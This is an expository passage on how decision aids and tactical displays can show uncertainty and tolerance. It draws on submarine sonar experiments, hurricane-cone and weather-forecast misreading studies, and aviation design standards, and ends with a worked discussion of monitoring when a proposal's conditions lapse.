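A map can show the exact limit. Because the boats' speeds are 40 and 60 km/h, boat 1 arrives first wherever its distance to the vessel is less than two-thirds of boat 2's. Those points fill a disc with a radius of 38.4 km, centred 25.6 km behind boat 1 as seen from boat 2. The vessel's reported position is 0.8 km inside the edge. On a screen 40 cm wide that shows the whole disc, this gap is about 4 mm. Zooming in widens the gap but makes the edge look like a straight line beside the vessel. The map also has to update the edge, which moves 0.4 km closer to the vessel for every minute boat 1 waits.

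A band on a dial shows the present value, the limit and how fast the value is approaching the limit. The red and green bands on an aircraft's vertical-speed dial work this way, as did the bars on the Navy's response manager. But a dial has room for only one quantity.

A countdown is correct only if everything else is as assumed. If the vessel is 0.4 km nearer boat 2 than reported, boat 1 has 1 minute to leave, whatever time the countdown shows.

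Designers can get round this by converting distance into time. Boat 1 takes 2.5 minutes to travel a kilometre, so a position margin of ±1 km along the line becomes "lead 2 minutes, give or take 2.5". The coordinator sees at once that the margin is larger than the lead, but can no longer see that the vessel's position is what needs checking.

### Why passive sonar gives no range

Submarines are a good setting for studying these formats because their crews rarely know exactly where anything is. A submarine can send out a pulse of sound and time the echo, but the pulse reveals the submarine's own position. Prouty (2007) explains in *Displaying Uncertainty* that crews therefore mostly use passive sonar, which only listens. It provides a noise's bearing (its compass direction) and the time it arrived. The crew needs the range, course and speed of the source, which submariners call the contact,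 but bearings and times alone do not determine them.

Suppose a submarine is hovering, and a contact moves from bearing 090, due east, to bearing 080 in ten minutes. If the contact started 5 km away and is heading north, it has travelled 0.88 km, at 5.3 km/h. If it started 20 km away on the same course, it has travelled 3.53 km, at 21 km/h. The bearings in between also match, because the longer path is an enlargement of the shorter one. Brolese (2005), in *Graphic Representations of Uncertainty within Sub-Surface Environments*, notes that infinitely many combinations of range, course and speed can produce an identical signal. If the submarine were moving steadily, each possible range would imply a different course as well.

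The submarine has to manoeuvre to separate the possibilities. If it moves 1 km north over the next ten minutes, the contact will then be on bearing 081 if it is near and 073 if it is far. With perfect bearings, that difference would be enough to tell which it is.

Real bearings are noisy because pressure, temperature and salinity bend sound in the water. The crew can use other clues to estimate range. In this example, a contact that cannot exceed 40 km/h must be within 38 km. Prouty's rule of thumb is that a bearing changing by five degrees a minute usually means a close contact, and one changing by one degree a minute a more distant one. Even so, range is usually the least certain of the three quantities.

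Crews represent what they know as an *area of uncertainty*, a region on the map that contains the contact's true position with a stated probability. It is often an ellipse, and it shrinks as more bearings come in. But while the crew waits for it to shrink, the contact may turn, leave the area or detect the submarine.

The officer in charge therefore has to decide when the area is small enough. For a torpedo attack, it doesn't need to be very small, because a torpedo has its own sonar and can find a target near the point it was aimed at. The tolerance is how far the target can be from that point and still be found, but the ellipse shows only the margin of error.

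### Words, tables and ellipses

Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994), in *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making*, had 16 experienced submarine officers play the commander in eight simulated scenarios. They saw the uncertainty about a contact's position either described in words or drawn as an ellipse. The experimenters also varied the noise in the ocean and how well the system modelled the environment. The ellipse led to better range estimates only when the noise was high and the system had modelled the environment properly. It made no reliable difference to the officers' confidence.

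Both conditions are plausible. When there is little noise, the officer has little uncertainty to allow for, so showing it doesn't help much. When the model of the ocean is wrong, the ellipse is likely to be the wrong size or in the wrong place, so relying on it won't help. Calculated tolerances are also unreliable when the model behind them is wrong.

*Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014) cites that experiment as showing that ellipses significantly improve accuracy, but leaves out both conditions. The paper's own experiment compared a spatial display with a table. The participants were lieutenants who taught at the US Submarine School, all qualified to take charge of a submarine's movements as officer of the deck. Sixteen started, but one was called away. The seven whom the researchers classed as experts taught skills the task needed, such as tactics, and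 the eight non-experts taught other subjects, such as navigation.

Each officer worked through two single-contact scenarios, one with each display. Both displays showed the most likely solution (a combination of range, course and speed) on a map. The tabular display listed the alternative solutions as rows of numbers, while the spatial display showed them as lines and regions on the map and on two other plots. The officer manoeuvred the submarine to get better bearings, thought aloud, and announced when the solution was good enough to fire. The researchers then calculated whether a torpedo would have hit.

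The probability of a hit was 0.80 with the spatial display and 0.62 with the table. Experts had a hit probability of 0.84, and the type of display made no difference to them. Non-experts had a probability of 0.54 overall but 0.75 with the spatial display, which implies about 0.33 with the table. Officers took 582 seconds on average with the spatial display and 695 with the table, but this difference was not significant.

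The statistics are weaker than they look. Fifteen officers with two scenarios each should produce 30 results, but the paper reports 37 (27 hits and 10 misses). With 15 runs per display, the gap between 0.80 and 0.62 is about three hits. An ordinary chi-squared test on a gap that size gives about 1.2, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the .05 level, but the paper reports 6.5. For the comparison of experts with non-experts, the paper gives p < .02, but its chi-squared value of 3.82 corresponds to a p just above .05.

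The comparison is also flawed because the spatial display held more information than the table, as Kirschenbaum and colleagues acknowledge. One of the spatial plots graded every possible solution by how well it fitted the data, while the table listed only the most likely ones. The non-experts may have benefited from the extra information and not from the spatial format. The result is worth following up, but it is too uncertain to settle how a display should look.

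### Experts and everyone else

The difference between experts and non-experts is less surprising than the size of the effect. Submariners practise turning numbers into mental pictures, and Kirschenbaum and colleagues remark, from anecdotal evidence, that experts have a feeling for how uncertain a solution is and how much uncertainty is acceptable. A non-expert who sees the ellipse clearly still has to learn how small it must be for the solution to be acceptable.

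Uncertainty itself, not just how it is displayed, seems to affect novices more than experts. In *The Impact of Uncertain Contact Location on Situation Awareness and Performance*, university students and expert submariners tracked contacts in a simulated submarine control room while the experimenters varied how uncertain the contacts' locations were. Greater uncertainty increased the students' workload and moderately impaired their performance and situation awareness. It did not affect the experts' situation awareness or the accuracy of the picture they compiled.

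The students, however, worked in a laboratory and the experts in a real submarine combat system, so the contrast between the groups reflects the equipment as well as the people. The experimenters measured awareness by asking participants questions during the task, which participants could accept when they were ready. Students took 2.18 seconds on average to accept a question and experts took 20. Experts who took longer had a more accurate picture of the situation, perhaps because they finished what they were doing first. This matters to designers because an expert may not look at a new message about tolerance for 20 seconds, and a short tolerance may have run out by then.

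Prouty had thirty submariners of different ranks estimate ranges from moving areas of uncertainty. Ten were commanding or executive officers, ten were department heads and ten were fire control technicians, the enlisted specialists who calculate solutions. Prouty expected accuracy to differ between the groups, but found no significant difference. The display might have made up for differences in experience, but Prouty tested no group without the areas of uncertainty, so the three groups might have been equally accurate anyway.

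### Should the format match the problem?

Kirschenbaum and colleagues propose the *representation match hypothesis*, which holds that people should perform better when a display presents uncertainty in the same form as the main quantity in the problem. The display should use space if the question is where something is, and time if the question is when something will happen. Numbers are best when the operator has to calculate. The task can matter more than the setting, so an officer who needs the distance between two points on a map may be better off with a number.

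People have to translate a tolerance when its form does not match the task. An officer who reads "range 9,000 to 14,000 metres" in a table has to picture that interval on the map, which takes effort that could go into the decision.

Some support for the hypothesis comes from a pilot study that tracked the eyes of five officers, all of whom had been commanding or executive officers. They spent 66 per cent of the time looking at spatial displays and 27 per cent looking at tables or text, but the difference was not significant with so few people. The result is also indirect evidence at best, since the officers may have been using the map for something other than judging uncertainty.

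Better evidence comes from the officers' speech. In the main experiment, the researchers counted remarks that went beyond what was on the screen, such as an officer's own estimate of the range. These made up 31 per cent of remarks with the table and 27 per cent with the spatial display, a small but significant difference in the predicted direction. Experts and non-experts both showed this pattern, but only the non-experts scored more hits. Saving effort therefore does not always improve the decision, and it probably matters most to people who have little effort to spare.

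The submarine task was about location, so a timing task is needed to tell whether spatial displays of uncertainty are better in general or only for problems of location. Kirschenbaum and colleagues report that Mahan and colleagues (1998) asked people to judge when a ship would arrive at a pier. The display showed the uncertainty spatially, as a number, or as an animation that grew larger or faster as the uncertainty increased. Only the animation improved performance under the most difficult conditions.

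This is the most useful result for the hypothesis because the spatial format did worse. It is no evidence for countdowns, though, because the animation showed how uncertain the arrival time was, not how long anyone had left to act. A direct test would give the same people a problem of place and a problem of timing, each with a map and a time display containing equal information, and check whether the better format depended on the problem.

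The hypothesis is also hard to apply when a problem has no obvious form. Finger and Bisantz (2002) found that blurred or blended icons helped people identify objects on a radar screen. Kirschenbaum and colleagues count this as a spatial task matched with a spatial format, but whether an object is friendly or hostile is not a matter of place. One could equally call the task a question of category and predict that a word or a percentage would work better.

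*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) describes a test of two designs for a military map display on which software had identified targets with varying certainty. In one design, a label beside each target gave the probabilities. In the other, users had to hold the pointer over a dot to see them. A simulated battle paused at decision points so that the researchers could assess what users understood. Users were more aware of the situation with the labels.

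This fits the match hypothesis, but a simpler explanation is that people read information more reliably when they don't have to look for it. The sample was small and included only these two designs, so it can't show which explanation is right. The simpler one is enough to support a practical rule that if a proposal depends on a tolerance, the operator should not have to point at something to find it.

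In the rescue boat example, the hypothesis doesn't settle which quantity is the main one. Which boat arrives first is a question of time, but the main uncertainty is about a place. A coordinator may need both a map, which makes the position error easy to see, and a time scale, which shows its consequence.

### Which ellipse to draw

A designer who chooses a region on the map must also choose its probability. If errors follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, a 95 per cent ellipse is about twice as wide as a 50 per cent ellipse and covers more than four times the area, although both come from the same data.

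Brolese had 24 university students track an enemy submarine in easy or difficult scenarios and decide when to fire. The displays showed ellipses of 50, 75, 95 or 99 per cent, a dot without an ellipse, or only a table. The display made little difference on most measures, but it did matter when students gave a minimum and maximum for the enemy's range. Allowing for the width of these intervals, students with the 95 and 99 per cent ellipses did best at including the true range.

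Prouty reports that even with the 95 per cent ellipse, the students' intervals contained the target only about 60 per cent of the time.

A year later, according to Prouty, Brolese and Huf found instead that 50 per cent ellipses led to consistently better decisions about proximity than the 95 per cent ellipses Australian submariners were using. The most likely reason for the conflict is that the questions were different. A wide ellipse helps someone who wants to know the outer limits of where a contact might be, while a narrow one draws attention to where it probably is.

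The choice of probability level also seems to matter a good deal in the boat example. If the error in the vessel's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 km in every direction, the 50 per cent area is a circle with a radius of 0.59 km. This circle lies entirely inside the disc where boat 1 is faster, so the proposal looks safe. The 95 per cent circle has a radius of 1.22 km and crosses the edge of the disc, so the same proposal looks doubtful.

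Neither picture shows the chance of failure, which is about 5.5 per cent. About 12 per cent of the larger circle's area lies beyond the edge, so a coordinator who judged by area would overestimate the risk by a factor of two. The vessel is more likely to be near the centre of the circle than near its edge, but a plain outline does not show this. Shading could, but it takes longer to interpret.

Where the display also draws the tolerance, designers can base the region's probability on the highest chance of failure that the operation can accept. They can draw the region so that it touches the edge of the safe area when the proposal's chance of failure reaches that limit. This is a better way to choose the probability than asking which ellipse people like or estimate best with, but none of these experiments tried it.

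### What design standards ask for

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Human Factors Design Standard* (HF-STD-001B, 2016) covers the systems that the agency develops or buys, including those for air traffic control. It calls for decision aids to "estimate and indicate the certainty of analysis and provide the rationale for the estimate". This edition is still the one on the agency's page for the standard.

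That requirement uses "should", which in standards of this kind marks a recommendation. The FAA uses the binding "shall" in its requirements on failures, under which designers must make failures of automation obvious to the user and inform the user when the automation's performance declines. Only the recommendation covers a system that is working normally but whose advice is uncertain.

The FAA's wording covers the confidence rating and the reasons for it, but not tolerance. The proposal "Boat 1, about 95 per cent certain, with the vessel's position as the main doubt" would meet that wording, but a coordinator who then heard that the vessel was 1 km nearer boat 2 could not tell from the proposal that boat 1 was now the wrong choice.

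Other recommendations come closer, including that decision aids should alert the user when a problem is beyond their capability and that automated systems should indicate when data are missing, unreliable or invalid. Information should also be in the most usable format, "eliminating the need for the user to translate information", which is essentially the argument behind the match hypothesis. The aid should also give a short explanation first and more detail on request. For a tolerance, the first line would give the limit and the second the calculation behind it.

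Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021), in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*, drafted a replacement for the chapter on automation. Their draft separates the statement of certainty from the rationale, which now explains the recommendation instead of the estimate of certainty. An aid that followed the draft would have to explain why it recommended boat 1, but not why its certainty was only 95 per cent. This change would make the standard less useful to an operator who wants to know what could go wrong.

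The draft is more helpful in recommending that users be made aware of the information and rules an aid uses to select a solution. An aid often lacks something, such as the weather, that a person would take into account. A user who doesn't know this may trust the aid too much, or may think it is broken when it is not. The draft also recommends that an aid offer a recommendation as long as it is at least 70 per cent reliable. The choice of Boat 1 would meet this threshold even if the boat left a minute late, when the chance that the choice is right is 79 per cent. However, a single threshold doesn't reflect how serious a wrong choice would be.

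The US military's equivalent is MIL-STD-1472H, which covers information systems in section 5.17. Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022) reports an audit of ready-made interface components for space software against that section. The requirements it found not applicable to the components were often ones that the developer of each application has to meet. The application developer would have to specify a tolerance in any case, since a ready-made component can provide the dial but not the limit of the permitted band.

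European guidance is more recent and still changing. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for systems that can propose alternatives and "support" their "positions". It also asks for information on a system's capabilities and limitations, but only if the system converses in natural spoken language. EASA reasons that a human-like manner may make users too optimistic about what the system can do. An arrow on a map could have the same effect if it is drawn with no sign of uncertainty.

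EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August 2026. It extends the guidance to more techniques and to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

EASA's summary of its approach, submitted to the International Civil Aviation Organization, defines transparency and explainability as the information needed to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". Because it includes assumptions, this definition is closer to validity conditions than the FAA's requirement on certainty is. The summary also calls for a level of explanation that suits the safety and operational context, but does not specify whether a pilot sees "assumes the other aircraft holds its course" or a figure for how far that aircraft may turn.

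Binding rules are still some way off. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period for EASA's first proposed AI regulations closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not responded to the comments by September. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and a second proposal will adapt these standards to particular areas of aviation.

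## How people misread stated margins

An operator can see a stated margin clearly and still misunderstand it. Psychologists have studied such misreadings mainly with weather forecasts, hurricane maps, phone maps and graphs. Most of their participants were students or members of the public with plenty of time to think, but operators could make all the same mistakes with a tactical display.

| What the operator sees | What the operator may wrongly conclude |
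| --- | --- |
| "Contact at 11 to 13 km" | The contact is moving from 11 km to 13 km |
| An area of uncertainty that ends just short of a friendly ship | The contact cannot be near the ship |
| A band that widens along a formation's predicted track | The formation is spreading out |
| A plain circle around a contact | The contact is equally likely to be anywhere inside |
| "±100 metres", meaning one standard deviation | The error is hardly ever more than 100 metres |
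| "Likely hostile" | 60 per cent to one officer, 95 per cent to another |
| "Within 200 metres", meant as a margin of error | The proposal holds even if the position is wrong by 200 metres |
| Two separate tolerances | Both errors together are safe |

The two mistakes about tolerances follow from the arithmetic of the rescue boats. Researchers have observed versions of all the others.

### A range read as a forecast of change

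*The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) compared single-number temperature forecasts with forecasts that gave an interval. The interval made people more decisive and better at spotting unreliable forecasts, but some mistook it for a forecast of something else.

*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) describes people mistaking the margin of error in a temperature forecast for the day's range of temperatures. Participants saw forecasts of the daytime high and the night-time low, each with a bracket around the best estimate marking the range that would contain the actual temperature with 80 per cent probability. Although a prominent key explained every number, 36 per cent of participants thought the top of the bracket was the daytime high and the bottom was the night-time low. This led to worse decisions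 about heat and freeze warnings.

Joslyn and Savelli call this a *deterministic construal error*, mistaking a statement of uncertainty for a definite quantity. They suggest that people do it without noticing, because one outcome is easier to think about than several outcomes with probabilities. Participants also expected to see daily highs and lows, because weather websites often show them. An officer used to watching a contact's range open and close may well read "11 to 13 km" in a similar way, as the contact's smallest and largest range.

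The researchers tried several redesigns. They used broken lines, blurred the ends of the range, turned the bracket around, put the key inside it, and added a line marking the day's actual rise and fall. People still made the error at about the same rate. Some made it even when the forecast gave only the best estimate and a plus-or-minus figure, which they had to add or subtract to reach the wrong answer.

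Replacing the picture with a sentence that gave the same numbers did work. With the text version, 94 per cent of participants identified the forecast high and low correctly, and their decisions were as good as with the bracket. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) also found in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* that leaving out the picture eliminated the error.

Tactical displays can't simply follow this advice. In an experiment by Cheong and colleagues (2016), cited by Joslyn and Savelli, people decided whether to evacuate from a wildfire. Maps coloured by likelihood led to better decisions than text when time was short, but made little difference otherwise. A contact's position also has to be shown on a map. A reasonable compromise is to keep the map and state the margin in words beside it, for example "now at 12 km, could be wrong by 1 km".

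Savelli and Joslyn found the error by accident when they asked for the most likely temperature. Most experiments on displays of uncertainty begin by telling participants that the display shows uncertainty, so they cannot show whether participants would have realised this on their own. The error may therefore be more common than the literature suggests.

### Edges and widths on hurricane maps

The best-known display of a moving object's uncertain position is the "cone of uncertainty" that the US National Hurricane Center has published on its website since 2002. According to *Cone of Uncertainty* (2019), a literature review for NOAA, which runs the centre, forecasters place circles along the forecast track, each big enough to contain two-thirds of the forecasting errors of the previous five years, and draw an outline around them. The cone widens because forecasts are less accurate further ahead,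 and it does not show the size of the storm.

Many people misread a hurricane forecast cone as showing the storm getting larger. In Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr's *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (2017), students saw either a cone or a set of separate possible tracks. They judged how large or how strong a hurricane would be if it reached an oil rig at a marked point. At the centre of the forecast, students with the cone increased their size estimates by 0.69 of a step more than the others on a nine-step scale, and their wind speed estimates by 0.85 of a step more. When asked directly, 70 per cent of those with the cone said the display showed the storm getting larger, against 39 per cent of those with separate tracks.

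Padilla and colleagues attribute this to the cone's border, which a computer model of visual attention identified as one of its most eye-catching features. People notice a growing shape, and a shape on a map usually stands for something physical. That would also explain why participants in an earlier study by Ruginski and colleagues (2016) expected more damage at later points on the track when they saw a cone, but less when they saw separate tracks.

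People also tend to treat the cone's edge as a sharp limit on where the storm can go, though the likelihood falls gradually across it. If the storm's possible paths follow a normal curve across the cone, with two-thirds of them inside, a point 10 per cent beyond the edge is about 83 per cent as likely to be on the path as a point 10 per cent inside it.

In *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories*, Witt and Clegg (2021) asked students whether to evacuate a town. The forecast was shown as either a cone or a burst of 18 small squares that moved along possible paths. With either display, students evacuated about 95 per cent of the towns well inside the cone's boundary. Beyond the boundary, they evacuated 8 per cent with the cone and 39 per cent with the moving squares.

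There was no correct rate of evacuation, since the instructions set no penalty for either mistake, but nothing in the forecast justified so sharp a drop at the edge. The instructions for the cone even stated that it contained 67 per cent of the predicted paths. The difference between the displays is large, but the analysis used data from only eight students. (The paper also reports a total of 6,912 decisions, but eight people making 108 decisions with each of two displays would make 1,728.) In a further experiment, still lines worked about as well as moving squares, so the benefit does not depend on animation.

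People misread storm forecasts drawn as separate tracks in a different way, by treating each track as a prediction. The tracks are only a sample of what the storm might do. Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students such forecasts with two oil rigs about 100 km apart and asked which rig would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig nearer the centre of the forecast. Students chose the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials when the nearer rig lay on a track, and in 304 of 688 when the farther rig lay on one instead. A ship's officer looking at a contact's possible tracks could similarly think that the gaps between the lines are safe.

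Attempts to correct misreadings of the cone have had mixed results. Of about 100 people interviewed around Fort Myers and Punta Gorda, Florida, after Hurricane Charley in 2004, more than 90 per cent had heard that the storm would hit Tampa, where the line down the middle of the cone came ashore, and did not realise until too late that it could hit them. In 2009 the centre made the cone without the line the default, and in 2011 it added a statement that the cone does not represent the storm's size and that hazards can occur outside it. Yet an assessment after Hurricane Matthew in 2016 found that the public and the weather service's partners still focused on the "skinny black line" and treated the cone as the area of impact.

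More direct wording has worked better. Joslyn and Savelli report an experiment by Boone and colleagues (2018), who told participants that the cone's width "tells you nothing about the size or intensity of the storm". Fewer participants then took the width as a sign of either. The instruction rules out one specific mistake, which may be why it worked when a general key to the weather bracket did not. Adding more information to the map seems less useful. Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* describes a survey on a newer cone that also marks inland watches and warnings. The new version helped respondents find areas under a watch but not areas under a warning, and it did not change how much danger they thought they were in.

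### Where in the circle the object is

In *Where Are You?*, Hegarty, Friedman and colleagues studied what people believe about the inside of a position circle like the one on a phone. They showed students a map with either a plain blue circle or a disc that faded towards its edge, and asked them to click on their most likely location. Most correctly aimed for the centre with both displays.

The centre of the circle is a good guess at the object's position, but the object is rarely very close to it. With a two-dimensional normal distribution and a 95 per cent circle, the object has only a 3 per cent chance of lying within a tenth of the radius from the centre, and a 53 per cent chance of lying within half the radius. Someone who thought every point in the circle was equally likely would put the second figure at about 24 per cent and search too far out. Joslyn and Savelli cite some studies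 in which people assumed a fairly flat spread inside a stated range, and others in which they assumed something closer to a normal curve.

Hegarty and colleagues also showed students two circles of different sizes and told them the circles came from two phones in the same place. The best estimate lies between the centres, nearer that of the smaller circle. If the standard deviations are 40 and 60, the smaller circle gets a weight of 60²/(40² + 60²), or 69 per cent. Over two experiments, 47 per cent of the 137 students chose a point between the circles but nearer the smaller one, and five of them came very close to the ideal weights. Another 23 per cent chose the middle, ignoring the difference in size, and 7 per cent chose the centre of the smaller circle.

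Those are encouraging results for people with no training. However, the two circles never overlapped, and Hegarty and colleagues point out that if participants had not been told both phones were in the same place, the sensible conclusion would be that the circles showed two different places. An officer who averaged two sonar positions in this way could settle on a point outside both margins of error.

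In the second experiment, students clicked on a single location more consistently with the faded disc, whose dark centre was easy to find. With two locations, they were more consistent with plain circles, whose sizes were easier to compare. *Interpreting Visualizations of Uncertainty on Smartphone Displays* describes a related task, in which people knew where they were and judged which of two phones had located them better. Faded discs led people to choose the nearer centre, while plain circles led them to choose the smaller circle and produced more accurate judgments. The nearer centre can easily be the worse estimate. For example, a phone 20 metres out with a standard deviation of 20 metres gives the true location over five times the probability density that a phone 15 metres out with a standard deviation of 60 metres does.

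### Bars and circles with different meanings

Two intervals can look identical and mean different things. A bar on a graph may show a standard error, which covers the true value about 68 per cent of the time, or a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is nearly twice as long. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (Belia, Fidler and colleagues, 2005) tested whether published researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine could tell how the two should be read. Participants saw two averages with error bars on a web page and moved them apart until they judged the difference to be just statistically significant. At that point, 95 per cent intervals should still overlap a little, while standard-error bars should have a gap between them. Answers from 473 people suggested that many did not adequately distinguish the two kinds of bar.

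On a tactical display, the same confusion makes a large difference to the risk. If "±100 metres" is one standard deviation, the error exceeds 100 metres about a third of the time. If it is a 95 per cent margin, the error exceeds 100 metres one time in 20, and if it is an integrity bound of the kind used in aviation, at most one time in 100,000. Designers can also make mistakes with margins. Hegarty and colleagues drew their circles with a radius of two standard deviations and described them as 95 per cent intervals. Two standard deviations cover 95 per cent of errors along a line, but a circle with that radius contains only 86 per cent of positions.

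Some people also wrongly assume that overlapping error bars always mean there is no significant difference, according to *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*. Suppose one vehicle should arrive in 18 minutes and another in 21, each give or take 2 minutes at the 95 per cent level. If the errors are independent, the first vehicle will arrive first 98 per cent of the time, even though the ranges overlap between 19 and 20 minutes. If bad weather delays both alike, the first vehicle is even more likely to arrive first. Belia and colleagues found that researchers also neglected whether two averages were independent.

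People who misread an error bar often don't notice. *Improving the visual communication of environmental model projections* describes a survey that asked participants to read a minimum and a maximum from a plot whose bars showed the standard deviation. The bars don't contain that information, but fewer than 10 per cent of participants said so, and confidence remained high. Printing the probability next to the margin, as in "±100 metres, 19 times in 20", could help, but operators in a hurry might not read it.

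### "Likely", "possible" and "30 per cent"

Words avoid the problem of mistaken shapes, but people interpret the same word differently. Joslyn and Savelli report that people have assigned "likely" anything from 50 to 99 per cent, while interpretations of "possible" clustered at about 5 per cent and about 55 per cent. Two officers who agree that an attack is possible may therefore be preparing for very different situations.

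Numbers convey likelihood better than words do, and in Joslyn's experiments people with no more than a high-school education benefited from them as much as college graduates. But readers need to know what the number refers to. When Fleischhut and colleagues (2020) asked Germans what a 30 per cent chance of rain meant, most chose an explanation in which rain was certain but would cover only 30 per cent of the area or last only 30 per cent of the time. An earlier study by Joslyn and colleagues reduced this error by stating both outcomes, as in "70 per cent chance of rain and 30 per cent chance of no rain".

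The same wording would suit a confidence rating. "60 per cent" beside a proposal to warn an aircraft might refer to the aircraft's identity or to the warning. "60 per cent chance that warning is the right action, 40 per cent that it isn't" is longer but hard to misunderstand. Where that doesn't fit, designers can give a phrase a fixed value and teach it to users, as Tatasciore and colleagues did with "somewhat confident" and "highly confident", though the value then holds only for that system.

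### A margin taken for a tolerance

Margins of error and tolerances are easy to confuse because they have the same units, can be described in the same words, and can both be drawn on a map as a circle around a position.

The confusion is most dangerous when a sensor gets worse. In the earlier case, with a tolerance of ±50 metres and a 95 per cent margin of ±100 metres, the position is within tolerance 68 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation of the error doubles, the displayed margin grows to ±200 metres and the position is within tolerance only 38 per cent of the time. An officer who mistook the displayed margin for a tolerance would think the proposal had become twice as robust.

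None of the weather, hurricane, phone or error-bar studies tested this mistake, on operators or anyone else, so they don't show how often it would happen. The closest evidence comes from Belia and colleagues, who found that even people who publish statistics confuse intervals that look alike. A simple test could show operators the same proposal with a small and a large margin, and ask which version is safer to accept.

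Until someone runs that test, designers can at least use sentences with only one reading. "The position could be wrong by up to 100 metres" can only be a margin, and "still right if the position is wrong by up to 50 metres" can only be a tolerance. On a map, designers should not draw a tolerance as another circle in the same style as the margin.

### Separate limits taken as jointly safe

Stating tolerances separately encourages people to check them one at a time. In the rescue example, an officer who did this could approve a position error and a late departure that are each within tolerance but together send the wrong boat. Showing the tolerances as permitted bands on dials probably makes this mistake more likely. Suppose three quantities draw on the same slack and each needle is halfway to its limit. All three needles are in the green, but the combined errors have used one and a half times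 the available slack, so the proposal has already failed.

Those studies did not test this mistake either. Grounds and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Their participants gave percentages that added up to more than 100 when asked for each one separately, which suggests that people judge chances one by one without checking that they are consistent. A display could add up the errors so far and show the remaining slack on a single scale. In theory, this would prevent the mistake, but it would also hide which error matters most.

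### What carries over to trained operators

Expertise in a subject only partly protects people from misreading margins. In research that Joslyn and Savelli review, a third of professional weather forecasters thought a stronger colour on a map of the probability of rain meant more rain. Almost half of a group of specialists in emergency management, farming, water and energy misread a grey area, which marked a probability of near-normal temperatures, as a plain forecast of normal temperatures. Sherman-Morris and Antonelli (2016) tested 40 people, including nine experts, on a map that combined a hurricane's possible track with its damaging winds, and some of those with meteorological training misread it.

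Familiarity with the display probably matters more. In one of Joslyn's later experiments with the temperature bracket, people made fewer errors after the first trial. Someone who works at the same console every day is unlikely to keep reading a range as a forecast of change. The risk of misreading is greater after a software update, or when an officer moves to a ship where the same circle has a different meaning.

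Practice corrects only the mistakes that people notice. An officer who takes "likely" to mean 90 per cent, when the designers meant 65, would have to keep a tally over many proposals to discover the mistake. Someone who takes a margin for a tolerance may not notice for months, because most errors are small. Of the misreadings students make, these are the ones experienced operators are most likely to make too.

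Time pressure could make all of these misreadings more common. Joslyn and Savelli blame fast, automatic thinking for the deterministic error, and an operator with ten seconds has little time to think more slowly. But a trained operator may automatically read the margin correctly. The studies of students with unlimited time cannot show how time pressure affects trained operators.

The results fairly consistently suggest that instruction alone does not prevent misreading. Students who had taken a statistics course combined the two phone circles no differently from those who had not. Errors did not fall when an experimenter read the key to the temperature bracket aloud before the first trial, but they did fall when people used the forecast to answer questions. Training should therefore have operators use the display on cases that expose a misreading, such as a ship just outside an area of uncertainty.

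Rewording can help trained people as well as the public. Some pilots responded in the wrong direction to the collision-avoidance order "Adjust vertical speed", and its designers eventually replaced it (see *Collision-avoidance advice in aircraft cockpits*).

To find such problems before a system enters service, Joslyn and Savelli recommend asking people what a display means before telling them it shows uncertainty. Each person should see only one format, because people learn from a clear format how to read the next one. A developer could do this with a few dozen officers and a printed screenshot.

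## What happens when a condition lapses

A proposal can be right when the system issues it and wrong a minute later. A system that has calculated a proposal's tolerance can keep comparing it with new data and alert the operator when the proposal no longer holds. Robotics researchers have built software that does something similar, but they know much less about how operators respond when a system withdraws a proposal.

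### The monitoring loop

When the system issues a proposal, it stores the conditions and the values it assumed. Each time new data arrive, it calculates the remaining margin, then stays silent, warns the operator, revises the limits or withdraws the proposal.

In the rescue example, boat 1 starts with a lead of 2 minutes and loses 2.5 minutes for every kilometre that the vessel is nearer boat 2. News might arrive like this:

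| News | Boat 1's lead | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 2 min | Propose boat 1 |
| Vessel is 0.2 km nearer boat 2 than reported | 1 min 30 s | Stay silent |
| Boat 1 will leave a minute late | 30 s | Warn, and cut the position tolerance to 0.4 km |
| Vessel is 0.5 km nearer boat 2 than first reported | −15 s | Withdraw boat 1, propose boat 2 |

A monitor that checked the two separate tolerances one at a time would stay silent throughout.

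The condition changes once somebody acts on the proposal. If boat 1 has been under way for 5 minutes and boat 2 is still in port, boat 1's lead is 7 minutes and the position tolerance is 2.8 km. A monitor that still used the earlier tolerance of 0.8 km might recall boat 1 unnecessarily.

If the measured position wavers around the limit, the system could alternate between the two boats. Designers can prevent this by requiring the other boat to be ahead by, say, 30 seconds before the system switches. The coordinator will sometimes keep a slightly slower boat, but that is usually better than changing the orders twice. (Pilots face a similar problem when a cockpit advisory reverses.)

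If position reports stop, the monitor keeps showing the last value of the lead, which looks reassuring. This is especially dangerous when target data is outdated. It is safer to keep widening the margin of error until a new report arrives. Forecasts such as the 40-minute expiry time also need recalculating with each new report.

### When to warn

Suppose an assistant advises a ship's officer to hold course past a vessel that is dragging its anchor. The advice is safe as long as the vessel drifts less than 0.8 km towards the ship's track. The vessel drifts 0.1 km a minute. Its anchor is equally likely to catch at any point in the first kilometre of drift, so 20 of 100 such vessels will drift too far.

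| Assistant warns after a drift of | Warnings per 100 vessels | Needless warnings | Time left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 km | 60 | 40 | 4 min |
| 0.6 km | 40 | 20 | 2 min |
| 0.7 km | 30 | 10 | 1 min |
| 0.8 km | 20 | 0 | None |

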